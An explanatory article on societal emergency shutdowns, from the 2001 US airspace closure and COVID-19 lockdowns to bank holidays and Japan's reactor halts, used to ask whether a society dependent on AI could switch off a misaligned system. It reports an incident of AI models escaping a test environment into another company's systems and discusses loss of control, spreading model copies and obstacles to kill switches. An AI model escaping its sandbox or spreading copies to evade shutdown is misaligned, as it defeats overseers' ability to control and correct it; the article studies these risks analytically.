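# Emergency shutdowns of whole societies, from the 9/11 airspace closure to COVID-19 lockdowns, and what they imply for switching off AI

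## The argument from past shutdowns

In an emergency shutdown, authorities order, or people agree to, a rapid halt of an activity that most of society relies on, in order to stop a danger. On 11 September 2001 the United States cleared its airspace within hours of the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. In early 2020 governments closed much of the world economy to slow the spread of COVID-19. People have since cited both events in debating whether a society that relied on artificial intelligence (AI) for its daily business could bring itself to switch it off.

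### Why dependence might keep a dangerous system running

Suppose a hospital hands the reading of its scans to an AI system. In the first year, its radiologists could take the work back overnight. Ten years later, most of them have retired, the hospital has built its timetable around the faster readings, and a day without the system means cancelled operations. Firms and government offices can become dependent in the same way. Each year, a shutdown would mean greater losses of money, services, lives and advantage over rivals. The worry is that these losses will become so large that people will leave a system running even if they suspect it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

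Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an organisation that keeps the legal right to shut an AI system down and physical access to the machines, but finds it harder and harder to act because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed handovers all reduce the harm from an interruption.

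Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry from safety engineering in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They model a system as a controller that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it, then look for ways each link can fail. In one scenario, which requires no mechanical fault, the human controllers recognise that they should take the AI offline but don't. Lost revenue, disrupted services or investors' demands for returns may deter them, and managers who have staked their reputations on the project may be slow to admit that anything is wrong.

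Competition is one reason the disruption from switching off AI would keep growing instead of levelling off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind firms that accept it, and that once AI sets the pace of business, everyone needs more AI to keep up. Armed forces face harsher pressure, because a country that removed AI from its defences would expose itself to rivals that had not.

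The other answer is the loss of skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people relearn an ability at a rate proportional to how much of it they still have. If *α* is the speed of learning and *ε* is the small remnant of skill left after full delegation, recovery starts at a rate of *α* × *ε*, which is close to zero when *ε* is. For example, a profession with almost no practitioners left has almost nobody to teach new ones. This result comes from the model's equations and no one has observed it in a whole society, but it is a reason to think that people could become dependent on AI much faster than they could reverse that dependence. The paper recommends regular practice without AI, similar to fire drills.

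*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a hypothetical end point of this process, where AI is embedded so deeply in power grids, communications and finance that nobody could shut it down without disrupting civilisation.

The more people depend on a system, the surer they must be that it is dangerous before switching it off looks worthwhile. Let *p* be people's estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do if left alone, and *e* the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent. Switching off looks worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *H* is larger than *C*, the loss caused by switching off. If a shutdown would prevent all the harm, and the harm is a hundred times the loss, people need only be a little more than 1 percent sure of the danger. If dependence makes the loss twenty times larger, they need to be more than 20 percent sure. Governments do not decide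 by formula, and they are probably slower to act than this one implies, because the loss falls at once on people who can complain about it, while the harm stays conjectural until it happens.

### The reply from 2001 and 2020

People who find the worry overdrawn point out that societies have already done things that would have seemed unthinkable a month earlier. Set out in full, their argument has five steps:

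1. Societies have accepted enormous costs, within hours or weeks, in order to stop a danger.
2. They accepted those costs because the threat was vivid.
3. A dangerous AI would become vivid in time.
4. Halting it would then be possible, and the halt would work.
5. So dependence on AI is a weaker obstacle to switching it off than it seems.

A vivid threat raises *p*, and may raise it faster than dependence raises *C*. But even if dependence turns out to be a weak obstacle, a shutdown could still fail for some other reason.

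In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk, complained that many stories of AI catastrophe rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", and argued that governments and the public were already proving it false. A forum post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, predicts that the response to an AI catastrophe would be much more like the response to the 2001 attacks than the response to COVID-19. The post replies to sceptics who expect a weaker response because the pandemic killed millions of people and governments afterwards did little to prevent the next one.

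Both camps cite the pandemic as evidence, but one is referring to the emergency halt of 2020 and the other to the lack of lasting precautions afterward. A society might be good at stopping in an emergency and bad at maintaining precautions. The forum post is about restricting research after a disaster, which would be far less disruptive than switching off systems that hospitals and banks already use.

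### What evidence could support each step

The claim about costs is the easiest to check, because it concerns past events. The useful facts are how fast officials acted, what the halt cost and how long people put up with it. However, "shutdown" covers different kinds of orders. A ground stop is an air traffic order that keeps aircraft from taking off but does not by itself bring down those already flying. A lockdown is a legal order to stay at home and close most workplaces, schools and shops. Part of the economic loss in 2020 came from voluntary distancing, in which people avoided others out of fear or caution without being ordered to, and that part is little evidence of what governments can impose.

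Public consent to a shutdown is also temporary. Political scientists use the term "rally effect" for a temporary rise in support for leaders and institutions during a crisis. A population may tolerate a shutdown only as long as the rally lasts, but a misaligned AI system might have to stay off until somebody had repaired it, and nobody could promise when that would be.

It is harder to show that vividness was the cause. A vivid threat is one that people can picture easily because it is recent and visible and has identifiable victims. Risk researchers use a related term, dread risk, for a danger that people fear more than you would expect from its death toll alone, because it seems catastrophic and uncontrollable. One commenter on the forum post suggested that people react most strongly to deaths that are sudden and unexpected, that could strike anyone, and that take the young. By that standard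 the attacks of 2001 were far more vivid than COVID-19, but the pandemic led to a much larger shutdown, so vividness cannot be the only cause.

Studying only 2001 and 2020 is selection on the outcome, because a shutdown occurred in both cases. The test must also include dangers that brought no shutdown, such as road deaths. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* notes that American roads have killed more than 350,000 people in a decade, and that even the most damaging urban freeways are hard to remove because too many people now depend on them. Someone worried about dependence will take this as proof that it makes things hard to shut down. A defender of the five steps can answer that road deaths come one or two at a time and never make a vivid threat. The example fits both accounts, so it cannot decide between them. A better test would be a danger that was vivid and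 disruptive to stop, but brought no shutdown.

Judging whether a dangerous AI would become vivid in time partly requires a forecast. Much of the debate is about the warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI event that alerts people to a greater danger. People would have to notice such an event, blame it on AI and draw the right lesson, and they could fail at any of these steps.

- Noticing can be slow. In July 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that OpenAI apparently took about a week to learn that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.
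- Blame may never settle. The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a pandemic that AI helped to cause, and points out that the origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved.
- The lesson may be the wrong one. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first. Any disaster that people survived would come from a much weaker system, and they might conclude that the real problem was terrorists using AI.

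If that last argument is right, it weakens the reply more than any finding about public opinion does, because there would be no moment when people could both see the truly dangerous system and stop it. The argument assumes that the dangerous system is very capable from the start. People would have much more room to respond to a system that blundered into causing harm.

### Willingness, authority and ability

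The step about halting combines three separate conditions. Willingness to halt is the readiness of the public, officials and operators to accept the consequences. Authority to halt is the legal right to give the order. Ability to halt is the practical means of carrying it out, which for AI includes finding the right machines, cutting them off and making sure that no copy runs elsewhere. The closures of 2001 and 2020 are evidence mainly about willingness. They are weaker evidence about the ability to halt AI, because shops have addresses and pilots follow instructions, but there may be no comparable way to stop a program that can run on many computers at once.

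Any one of the three can be missing while the others are in place. The controllers whom Barrett and colleagues describe have the right and the means to take their system offline but lack the will. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider the opposite case, in which American officials want to stop a runaway system by cutting its electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do it swiftly within the law. Even a lawful order might not be enough, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid.

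The phrase "AI kill switch" tends to blur these distinctions, because it can mean any technical or legal means of quickly halting an AI system, from revoking its access to closing a data centre. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it judges capable of catastrophic harm. The bill would supply authority but neither of the other two. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals of this kind leave unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when the order would be justified. The ability to shut systems down without much delay does exist in simple cases. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its own models for every user after an American export order gave it about 90 minutes to comply,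 as the law firm Spencer Fane recounts in *When the models move faster than the rules*.

Sienicki and Sienicki break the capacity to intervene into six factors. The first three, which make up most of ability, are whether people can observe what a system does, locate the process responsible and isolate its parts. The fourth is effective authority. The last two, how much depends on the system and whether an independent fallback exists, affect willingness because they determine how much harm switching off would do. Sienicki and Sienicki give no formula for combining the six and do not claim to measure them. They point out that redundancy can help or hinder a shutdown, since spare capacity keeps services going but spare copies of the dangerous process make it harder to stop. Ordinary good practice encourages spare copies. An off switch is more or less a single point of failure, and the essay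 *Can't we just unplug it?* observes that software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious design flaw and will pay to remove it.

The choice of what to halt matters as much as the method. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and would therefore restrict the training of more powerful models while letting existing ones run. This resembles a ground stop, which keeps planes from taking off but lets those already in the air fly on. It avoids most of the harm that a shutdown would do to people who depend on AI, but it works only while the existing models are safe to leave running. If one of them is dangerous, someone has to shut it down, which would disrupt the hospitals and banks that use it.

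The argument from past shutdowns applies only if people can still regain control of the AI system. Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system that acts on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response plans on the distinction between these two kinds of case. The shutdowns of 2001 and 2020 can help with the extremely costly cases, because they show how much disruption people will accept.

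A system may also move from one category to the other while people decide whether to shut it down. Peter Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly available models, the numbers that make up a trained model, come to about one terabyte, which is small enough to copy easily, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. People probably become more willing to shut a system down as its harm becomes plain, but they may become less able to do so over the same months as copies spread. The third and fourth steps therefore have to hold at the same time, and separate evidence for each does not establish that they will.

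## Closing US airspace on 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania as passengers fought back. By 12:16 p.m., three and a half hours after the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had cleared the country's skies of everything except military and emergency flights. Managers in the air traffic system, not the president, gave the order. They reached that decision in steps over about forty minutes.

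### From one region to the whole country

Regional centres direct planes in flight over the United States. A national Command Center, then in Herndon, Virginia, manages the flow of traffic between them and reports to FAA headquarters in Washington. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, used tapes, radar data and interviews to reconstruct what each did that day.

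The first halts were local. Shortly after the second plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03, staff at Boston Center worked out that a hijacker on the first plane had spoken of having "planes", in the plural, and they stopped all departures from the airports under their control. At 9:05 New York Center declared "ATC zero", meaning no aircraft could take off, land or pass through its airspace. Three minutes later a written order required planes already in that airspace to leave it, according to an article in the aviation trade publication AIN (2007). The same order held planes in the Washington and Cleveland regions that were bound for New York.

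By 9:25 the Command Center and headquarters knew that two planes had crashed and that controllers had lost track of a third airliner, American 77. A manager at the Command Center asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop. While the executives were still discussing it, the Command Center ordered one for all civilian flights, but thousands of planes were already in the air.

American 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37. The Command Center learned of it from the television news at 9:42, and its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, then told every FAA facility to land all aircraft at the nearest airport. About 4,500 landed without an accident. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) reported two weeks later that, for most airliners, the first suitable airport was usually the one they were already heading for. Some airlines were stricter, and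 Continental alone ordered 100 diversions. Gates at the big airports filled within minutes, and later arrivals had to park on the taxiways.

Controllers had been bringing planes down for well over an hour by the time the FAA finished the formal paperwork. Drawing on the agency's records at the National Archives, Dwyre recounts in *Shutting Down the Sky* that the FAA issued a notice closing all civil airports at 10:39 and Advisory 036, which suspended operations in the national airspace system, at 11:06. AIN could not see how the advisory differed from the orders before it.

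### Which times and numbers to trust

Sources disagree about some of these times, partly because they are timing different events. The Commission puts the national ground stop at 9:25, when the Command Center acted. AIN reports that the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, gave the order verbally at 9:26 and signed a written version at 9:29. The Commission's start time is better supported, since it checked official accounts against recordings and found several of them wrong. Chronologies compiled from messages arriving at headquarters are less reliable to the minute. For example, Kraus, the FAA historian, writes in *Looking Back on 9/11* that headquarters heard of the Pentagon crash at 9:32, more than five minutes before it happened.

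The landing order also has two reported times, 9:42 and 9:45. The Command Center heard about the Pentagon crash at 9:42. According to an account in the Rutgers Law Review's *Special Section*, based on FAA tapes and transcripts, Sliney gave the order "shortly after" that news. Garvey told Congress that the order went out at 9:45, and Monte Belger, her acting deputy, gave the 9/11 Commission the same time under oath. So the order probably went out at 9:45, prompted by the news at 9:42.

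The best estimate of the number of aircraft in the air is roughly 4,500, the figure given by the Commission, Belger and Dwyre. Other counts range from about 4,300, an early estimate, to 4,873, which Garvey gave in testimony to Congress on 21 September. Garvey counted only planes flying under instrument rules, which file a flight plan and stay in contact with controllers. The FAA later gave a total of 4,546 for all traffic at the time of the national order. Because that total is lower than Garvey's partial count, the two figures cannot describe the same moment.

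The time the operation ended is less certain. Belger and the National Archives both say the skies were clear by 12:16 p.m. AIN reported that the last airliner in the continental United States landed at 2:07 p.m., and in a follow-up article it gave the official time as 2:16. That is probably a misprint for 12:16, because AIN goes on to object that planes were landing "as late as" 2:07, which would make no sense if the official time were later. The official 12:16 has better support, but a few planes may have landed after it. Even if the last one landed at 2:07, the whole fleet was down within four and a half hours of the order.

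### Who decided, and by what right

It was Sliney's first day as national operations manager. At the 9/11 Commission's hearing, Senator Slade Gorton suggested to him that the two national orders "weren't yours to make". Sliney answered, "I believed I had the authority to do those things on that day." His job was to run the whole system safely and efficiently, and ground stops already covered Boston, New York and most of the East Coast, so he saw the national ground stop as an extension of those. He credited his supervisors and specialists with the landing order. He said they had been "searching for something more to do" and decided on it because of the Pentagon crash.

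The Department of Transportation said early on that its secretary, Norman Mineta, had ordered all aircraft grounded at 9:25. The Commission's account does not support this, since at 9:25 headquarters was still talking and the order that went out was a ban on take-offs. Belger testified that officials at the department were reaching the same conclusion at the same time, so their role was closer to confirming the landing order than giving it. When Gorton asked whether Sliney should have obtained permission first, Belger said no. The Command Center ordered ground stops every day, though never on that scale, and in his view it had the authority to order this one. The landing order, however, was not routine. Nobody at the hearing cited a rule that let an operations manager order every plane in the country to land, but nobody above Sliney tried to reverse his decision. Sliney said that no one had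 criticised him directly.

Other decisions that morning went much worse. At about 9:36 controllers in Cleveland, who were tracking the fourth hijacked plane, asked whether anyone had requested fighter jets. The Command Center replied that people well above them in the chain of command had to decide. Thirteen minutes later it prompted headquarters for a decision, and the man on the line said that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters never asked the military for help with that plane. Boston Center had also asked for a nationwide warning to pilots to secure their cockpits, and the Commission found no evidence that the Command Center acted on the request. A warning would have caused almost no disruption. The far more disruptive grounding was ordered within minutes, apparently because the people who could carry it out also thought they had the authority to order it.

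The US already had a plan for clearing its airspace during an attack on North America. The 1971 plan, called SCATANA (Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids), provided for grounding civilian aircraft, shutting down the radio aids that enemy bombers might navigate by, and prioritizing the flights that still had to operate. Within two weeks, AIN reported that officials had used the plan's key procedures without invoking it by name. But AIN concluded in a follow-up article that the FAA's managers probably did not know the plan existed. The agency had to fetch a copy from its archives afterwards.

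According to the clearest account, Scott's (2002) *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation*, General Ralph Eberhart, who commanded the joint US and Canadian air defence organisation NORAD, decided against invoking the full Cold War plan, SCATANA. His headquarters issued a directive saying that SCATANA was "not implemented" but that its priority codes would govern which flights could take off. The plan therefore played no part in the decision to land the planes, but its codes helped to manage the airspace afterwards. For about three days, a small office of Air Force reservists and FAA staff screened every flight that was not military, police, medical or firefighting. Treasury officials asked it to approve 200 flights carrying about $25 billion in cash to financial institutions, in case more attacks followed. Other requests concerned crash investigators and helicopters to evacuate oil rig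 workers before a storm.

The military had already grounded civilian aircraft over the United States and Canada three times between 1960 and 1962, for five to twelve hours each time, to rehearse air defence. The largest exercise, in October 1961, cancelled 2,900 airline flights and affected 125,000 passengers, but airlines had more than two months' notice, and some airports used the day to show visitors round the parked planes. According to the National Security Archive's *FAA Believed Second 9/11 Plane Heading Towards NY for Emergency Landing* (2005), the FAA's own chronology therefore calls the 2001 closure the first *unplanned* shutdown of civil aviation.

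### Canada takes the diverted flights

The United States stopped admitting planes that were already crossing the oceans towards it, and some had too little fuel to turn back. According to Transport Canada's *Four Days in September*, Canadian officials told 270 flights over the Atlantic to return to Europe and directed another 224, with more than 33,000 passengers, to Canadian airports. Canada also closed its own airspace, completely or partly, over four days. Early reports gave a figure of about 120 diversions, and Transport Canada says in its chronology that 224 is an updated total that differs from its first figures.

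The American closure therefore depended on Canada agreeing to accept planes when nobody could rule out that more of them had hijackers aboard. Two Korean Air jets, short of fuel, landed at Whitehorse in the Yukon under escort by Canadian fighters. In Gander, Halifax and other towns, officials searched bags, took passengers through immigration and found them somewhere to sleep. If Canada had refused, the United States would have had to let many of those flights in or leave them to run out of fuel.

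### The staged reopening

Bringing the planes down took a morning, but letting them up again took weeks. A day-by-day chronology from AIN (2007) covers the first week.

- **12 September.** Flights that had diverted to Canada could continue to their original destinations, and airlines could move empty planes and crews into position. The Command Center gave no date for a return to normal.
- **13 September.** Mineta reopened the skies to commercial flights at 11 a.m., but only at airports that had certified new security measures. The list of approved airports grew from 52 to at least 200 within three hours, and by 4:30 p.m. some 250 commercial aircraft were in the air. Mineta had also cleared private flying to resume that morning, but he reversed the decision at about 11 a.m. because the FBI and the CIA objected.
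- **14 September.** Private planes could fly again under instrument rules, outside zones of about 25 miles around New York and Washington.
- **16 September.** The FAA grounded crop dusters, which it had only just released, after warnings that attackers might use them to spread chemicals. They returned two days later, away from the busiest airports.
- **18 September.** Private flying under visual rules, in which pilots navigate by sight and need not file a flight plan, was still illegal everywhere but Alaska.

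FlightGlobal reported at the time that foreign airlines had to wait until they could show they met the new standards. Reagan National Airport, across the river from central Washington, stayed closed until 4 October, according to Moore County Airport's *This Week in Aviation History*.

The order of reopening roughly followed how well the authorities could see and control each kind of flying. Airliners came back first, from airports with security staff and control towers, and private planes came later. The country had about 460 airports with towers and more than 15,000 without, where officials admitted they could do little to prevent take-offs. On 12 September two F-16 fighters escorted a small Cessna to the ground in West Virginia. Some private operators gave false call signs to get into the air.

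### What the closure cost

Airlines lost money because the closure grounded their planes and because many passengers were afraid to fly after it ended. The government could not order those passengers to fly. *Aviation Assistance* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the industry's losses to both causes. The Department of Transportation's rule for paying airlines under the 2001 rescue law also distinguishes between direct losses from any federal ground stop and further losses that the attacks caused up to the end of that year. But the law's $5 billion covered both, so dividing it by the days of closure would not give the daily cost of the halt.

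The closure cancelled or postponed something like three million journeys. A typical weekday had about 40,000 flights and 1.6 million passengers, and ordinary airline service stopped on Tuesday morning and could not legally restart until late Thursday morning. Service then returned slowly. AIN counted only 9,822 airline and cargo flights by the end of Friday, and a week after the attacks 60 percent of commercial flights were operating.

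By then the main problems were low demand and delays from new security checks. On 18 September the first flight of the day on Delta's Washington–New York shuttle, which had moved to Dulles Airport, carried four passengers. The airlines announced lasting cuts of at least 20 percent in their schedules. Within a week of the attacks, Continental said it would lay off as many as 12,000 people and US Airways 11,000. Midway Airlines, already in bankruptcy, shut for good. An airline wouldn't cut a fifth of its long-term schedule over two lost days unless it expected fewer passengers for a long time, although Continental blamed its cuts on the airspace closure. Fear of flying also led some travellers to drive instead, and researchers have linked the switch to extra road deaths.

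On 13 September, the day commercial flights resumed, members of the House of Representatives introduced a $15 billion rescue plan for the airlines. Congress passed a larger one, the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, and President George W. Bush signed it on 22 September. In *Bailing Out Congress*, Lewinsohn (2005) values it at $18 billion and argues that Congress wanted only to steady the airlines for a short time and reassure the public. Besides the $5 billion in grants, the act offered the airlines loan guarantees. It also created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead, who could claim from it if they gave up the right to sue the airlines.

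The airlines grounded their planes on 11 September with no promise of payment, and the rescue law passed more than a week after they were allowed to fly again. The rescue therefore can't explain why they complied, though it may have made the closure easier to forgive.

### Why it could happen so quickly

The aircraft were the weapons, so stopping flights seemed to remove the danger directly. Officials didn't have to prove a chain of causes first, and they could assume that a shutdown would prevent nearly all the harm still to come (an *e* close to one). In hindsight, *e* was much lower. The last of the four planes had taken off at 8:42, long before the national ground stop, and hijackers had seized it by the time Sliney ordered everyone to land. Neither national order prevented any of the hijackings that the Commission established. Sliney could not have known that, because false reports of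 further hijackings kept arriving all morning, including one that the first plane was still flying towards Washington when it had already hit the North Tower. Given what officials knew, it was reasonable to close the airspace to guard against possible further attacks.

One organisation, the FAA, could also reach nearly everyone involved. It had about 17,500 controllers, airline pilots were used to following their instructions, and ground stops were already routine in bad weather and congestion. Landing was also normal for pilots, since every flight has to come down within hours anyway. The FAA had less control over private pilots who could take off without a tower's permission. Fighters had to force some of them down, and officials kept them grounded longest.

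Officials also had much less to fear from giving a mistaken order because they could reverse it. The planes, crews and runways were all still there on 13 September. An operations manager who turned out to be wrong would have disrupted a day's travel and could have started releasing flights that afternoon. Restarting was still far harder than stopping, because planes and crews were in the wrong cities and every airport had to pass a security review before it could reopen.

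Nobody had to decide that the closure was worth the losses it would cause. About three minutes passed between the news from the Pentagon and the order to land. Neither Sliney nor anyone else knew how long the skies would stay closed, whether passengers would come back or how many airline workers would lose their jobs. The closure is good evidence that a government can stop an activity very quickly when the people running it believe they have the authority to stop it, but much weaker evidence that a society will accept a large loss it knows about in advance.

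Mineta faced something closer to that choice over the next two days, when he had to decide whether to keep the skies closed. He kept the airlines grounded through Wednesday and let them fly again on Thursday, once airports could meet the new security rules. The security agencies persuaded him to keep private planes grounded, and that same day their trade group, the National Business Aviation Association, was calling for letters and phone calls in protest. Private flyers had lost the use of their planes for two days, after the deadliest terrorist attack in American history. The airlines had less reason to protest because their halt was already ending.

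## Other shutdowns, and dangers that brought none

Looking only at shutdowns that happened, such as the closures of 2001 and 2020, can make shutdowns seem like the typical response to a threat. Suppose a country faces 50 vivid threats in a century and shuts something down in response to five of them. A historian who studies only the shutdowns will find a vivid threat behind all five and may conclude that vivid threats lead to shutdowns, although nine times out of ten they did not. The historian would find the same pattern if the country had responded to 45 of the 50. The historian can't tell these two cases apart without also counting the threats that people lived with.

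Other cases can at least test whether vividness is enough, or even necessary.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Length | Main cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 1933 | A run on deposits | State governors, then the president | One week nationwide | Nearly all bank payments | An implicit guarantee of deposits |
| European airspace, 2010 | Volcanic ash | National air traffic bodies, under a standing rule | About six days | About $2.2 billion for airlines | A new limit that allowed flights through thin ash |
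| Japan's reactors, from 2011 | Meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi | No single body | Almost two years with none running, far longer for most | About ¥3.6 trillion in extra fuel in 2013 | New safety rules and restarts one by one |
| US ground stop, 2026 | Faulty radar and radio links | Air traffic managers | 4 hours 21 minutes | Thousands of cancelled flights | Technicians cut off the source of the fault |
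| Influenza, 1957 and 1968 | About a million deaths each | Health officials, who advised against closures in 1957 | No general closure | No cost of closure | Nothing to end |

### American banks in March 1933

Banks lend out most of the money people deposit, so even a sound bank can run out of cash if all its depositors want their money at once. In 1933 the United States had no federal deposit insurance, so each depositor had a reason to withdraw before the others.

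On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to save one in Detroit. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) describes how the closure caused the panic it was meant to prevent. People elsewhere saw it as proof that banks were unsafe, and in four weeks the cash held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, or about a third. By 4 March every state had closed banks or restricted withdrawals.

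Franklin Roosevelt became president that day. On 5 March he suspended all banking for four days, and later added three more. The entire American payments system had never stopped before. But the Associated Press had already counted 28 states with banks closed, so the national order caused much less new disruption than it would have in a normal week. Roosevelt relied on a doubtful reading of a 1917 wartime law, and Congress approved the closure in the Emergency Banking Act of 9 March.

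Closing the banks stopped withdrawals but gave people no reason to bring money back. Silber argues that the new law gave them one. It let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, issue emergency currency against a bank's ordinary assets, and Roosevelt privately promised to ask Congress to cover any losses on those loans. Together these amounted to full insurance for deposits in any bank that reopened, and newspapers reported that some bankers saw them that way. On 12 March Roosevelt told radio listeners that their money would be safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. Banks began to reopen the next day, and by the end of the month people had returned two-thirds of the cash they had hoarded.

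Other economists doubt that the bank holiday did much for the economy. Silber cites Temin and Wigmore, who credit the rise in share prices to Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation. Silber answers that the Dow Jones index rose 15 percent on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure. The return of the cash is stronger evidence for his view because it happened within weeks and concerned the banks directly. It is harder to tell which part of the policy brought the cash back, because the government's review of the banks, the guarantee and the broadcast all came within a few days. Dighe, in *Saving Private Capitalism*, examines the review, which was supposed to let only solvent banks reopen. Wigmore thought it too hasty to have created much confidence.

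The holiday also lasted much longer for some depositors than for others, because 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed on 12 April.

### Volcanic ash over Europe in April 2010

Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. In 1982 ash over Indonesia stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet, which glided clear of the ash before the crew restarted them. Under international guidance, pilots were to "avoid, avoid, avoid" ash in any concentration, according to *A history of ash and aviation*, by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator. This was practical when planes could fly round a plume, but in April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted and its ash spread over some of the world's busiest airspace.

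On 15 April NATS, which runs air traffic control in Britain, announced that from midday it would not handle commercial flights in contaminated airspace. Other countries followed as the ash reached them. The standing rule already required this, so officials did not have to weigh the danger against the losses before they acted.

At the peak, airlines cancelled almost 80 percent of flights, and the closure affected about ten million passengers. The trade site Airport Technology cites an Oxford Economics study that put airlines' losses at $2.2 billion. Oxford Economics also estimated that the world economy lost about €5 billion. The airlines' trade body, IATA, estimated the industry's losses at £1.1 billion, a lower figure that NATS's *Five years on from the Ash Cloud Crisis, what’s changed?* (2015) repeats.

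Many airlines thought the authorities had exaggerated the risk. An IATA spokesman asked in the magazine Wings why Europe's transport ministers had taken five days to meet. One reason was that each country controlled its own airspace. FlightGlobal pointed out that the European Union had no executive system for coordinating operational decisions.

Meanwhile the CAA was holding conference calls with almost 100 organisations to work out how much ash an engine could safely take in. On Sunday 18 April the engine makers wanted more data, and on Monday they still did not all agree. The CAA's board met at 17:30 on Tuesday and set the limit at 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. British airspace reopened at 22:00, and nine engine makers publicly backed the limit that day. The British closure had lasted just under five and a half days. AIN (2015) gives six days for Europe and NATS gives eight,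 probably because some areas took longer to reopen.

The closure ended while the volcano was still erupting, because regulators changed the amount of ash they would accept. Airlines were losing hundreds of millions of dollars a day at the time, and the evidence is mixed on whether the safety standard gave way to commercial pressure. By Monday test flights had found only low levels of contamination, and the new limit was strict enough that airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland closed again in early May when the ash exceeded it. Commercial pressure probably explains why regulators set a limit within five days, after years without one, better than it explains the limit they chose.

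On 11 May the British and Irish authorities relaxed the rules further by removing a 60-nautical-mile safety buffer around the predicted ash, FlightGlobal reported. Airspace that would previously have closed could now open, according to a British government notice, *New measures to reduce flight disruptions*. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in 2011, airlines could fly through denser ash if they had prepared a safety case, and the disruption in Britain was much smaller. The earlier shutdown had been very expensive, and by 2015, according to AIN, most European states had decided against another wholesale closure.

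### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant melted down. Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied just under 30 percent of its electricity. All of them stopped over the next 14 months, although nobody ordered the whole industry to close.

In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the operator of the Hamaoka plant, which stands in an area at high risk of a major earthquake, to shut it down. The company agreed, although Kan had no legal power to compel it. Most of the other surviving reactors kept running until their next routine inspection, which the law required about every 13 months. Operators then could not restart them, because the government wanted new safety tests and local governors withheld their consent, which custom required for a restart. The last reactor stopped in May 2012.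 Two ran again from July 2012 until September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

Officials had to act to stop a running reactor, but once it had shut down for inspection, it stayed off unless they let it restart. Opponents of nuclear power therefore never had to win a national decision to close the industry, while the power companies had to win approval for each restart. The first reactor to pass the new safety rules, at the Sendai plant, restarted in August 2015, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2024.

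The country could also meet its electricity needs without them, because power companies burned more imported gas, coal and oil, and people used less electricity. The government estimated that the extra fuel cost about ¥3.6 trillion, or roughly $35 billion, in the 2013 fiscal year alone. High fuel prices and a weak yen raised that cost.

Higher electricity prices may also have killed people. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices had risen by different amounts. They found that higher prices led people to use less electricity, which raised deaths in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of the population. An earlier estimate had attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima, so they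 concluded that halting nuclear power had killed more people than the accident.

That comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because it leaves out any accident the shutdown prevented, and the government could have reduced deaths by helping people pay for heating. But the study does help explain why the shutdown could last. People had seen the explosions at Fukushima on television, while nobody could identify a particular person who had died because electricity was expensive.

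### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

Neither an attack nor public alarm prompted the American ground stop of November 2026. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centres (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Controllers had intermittent trouble with both their main and backup lines (Funk, *FAA leader to face Congress*, 2026). The FAA's Command Center ordered a nationwide ground stop at 3:54 p.m., and the agency lifted it at 8:15 p.m. About 3,500 flights were already in the air when the order went out (ABC News, *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

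The president did not make the decision. He heard about it within half an hour of the FAA's order, according to CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* (2026). The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the order as a precaution.

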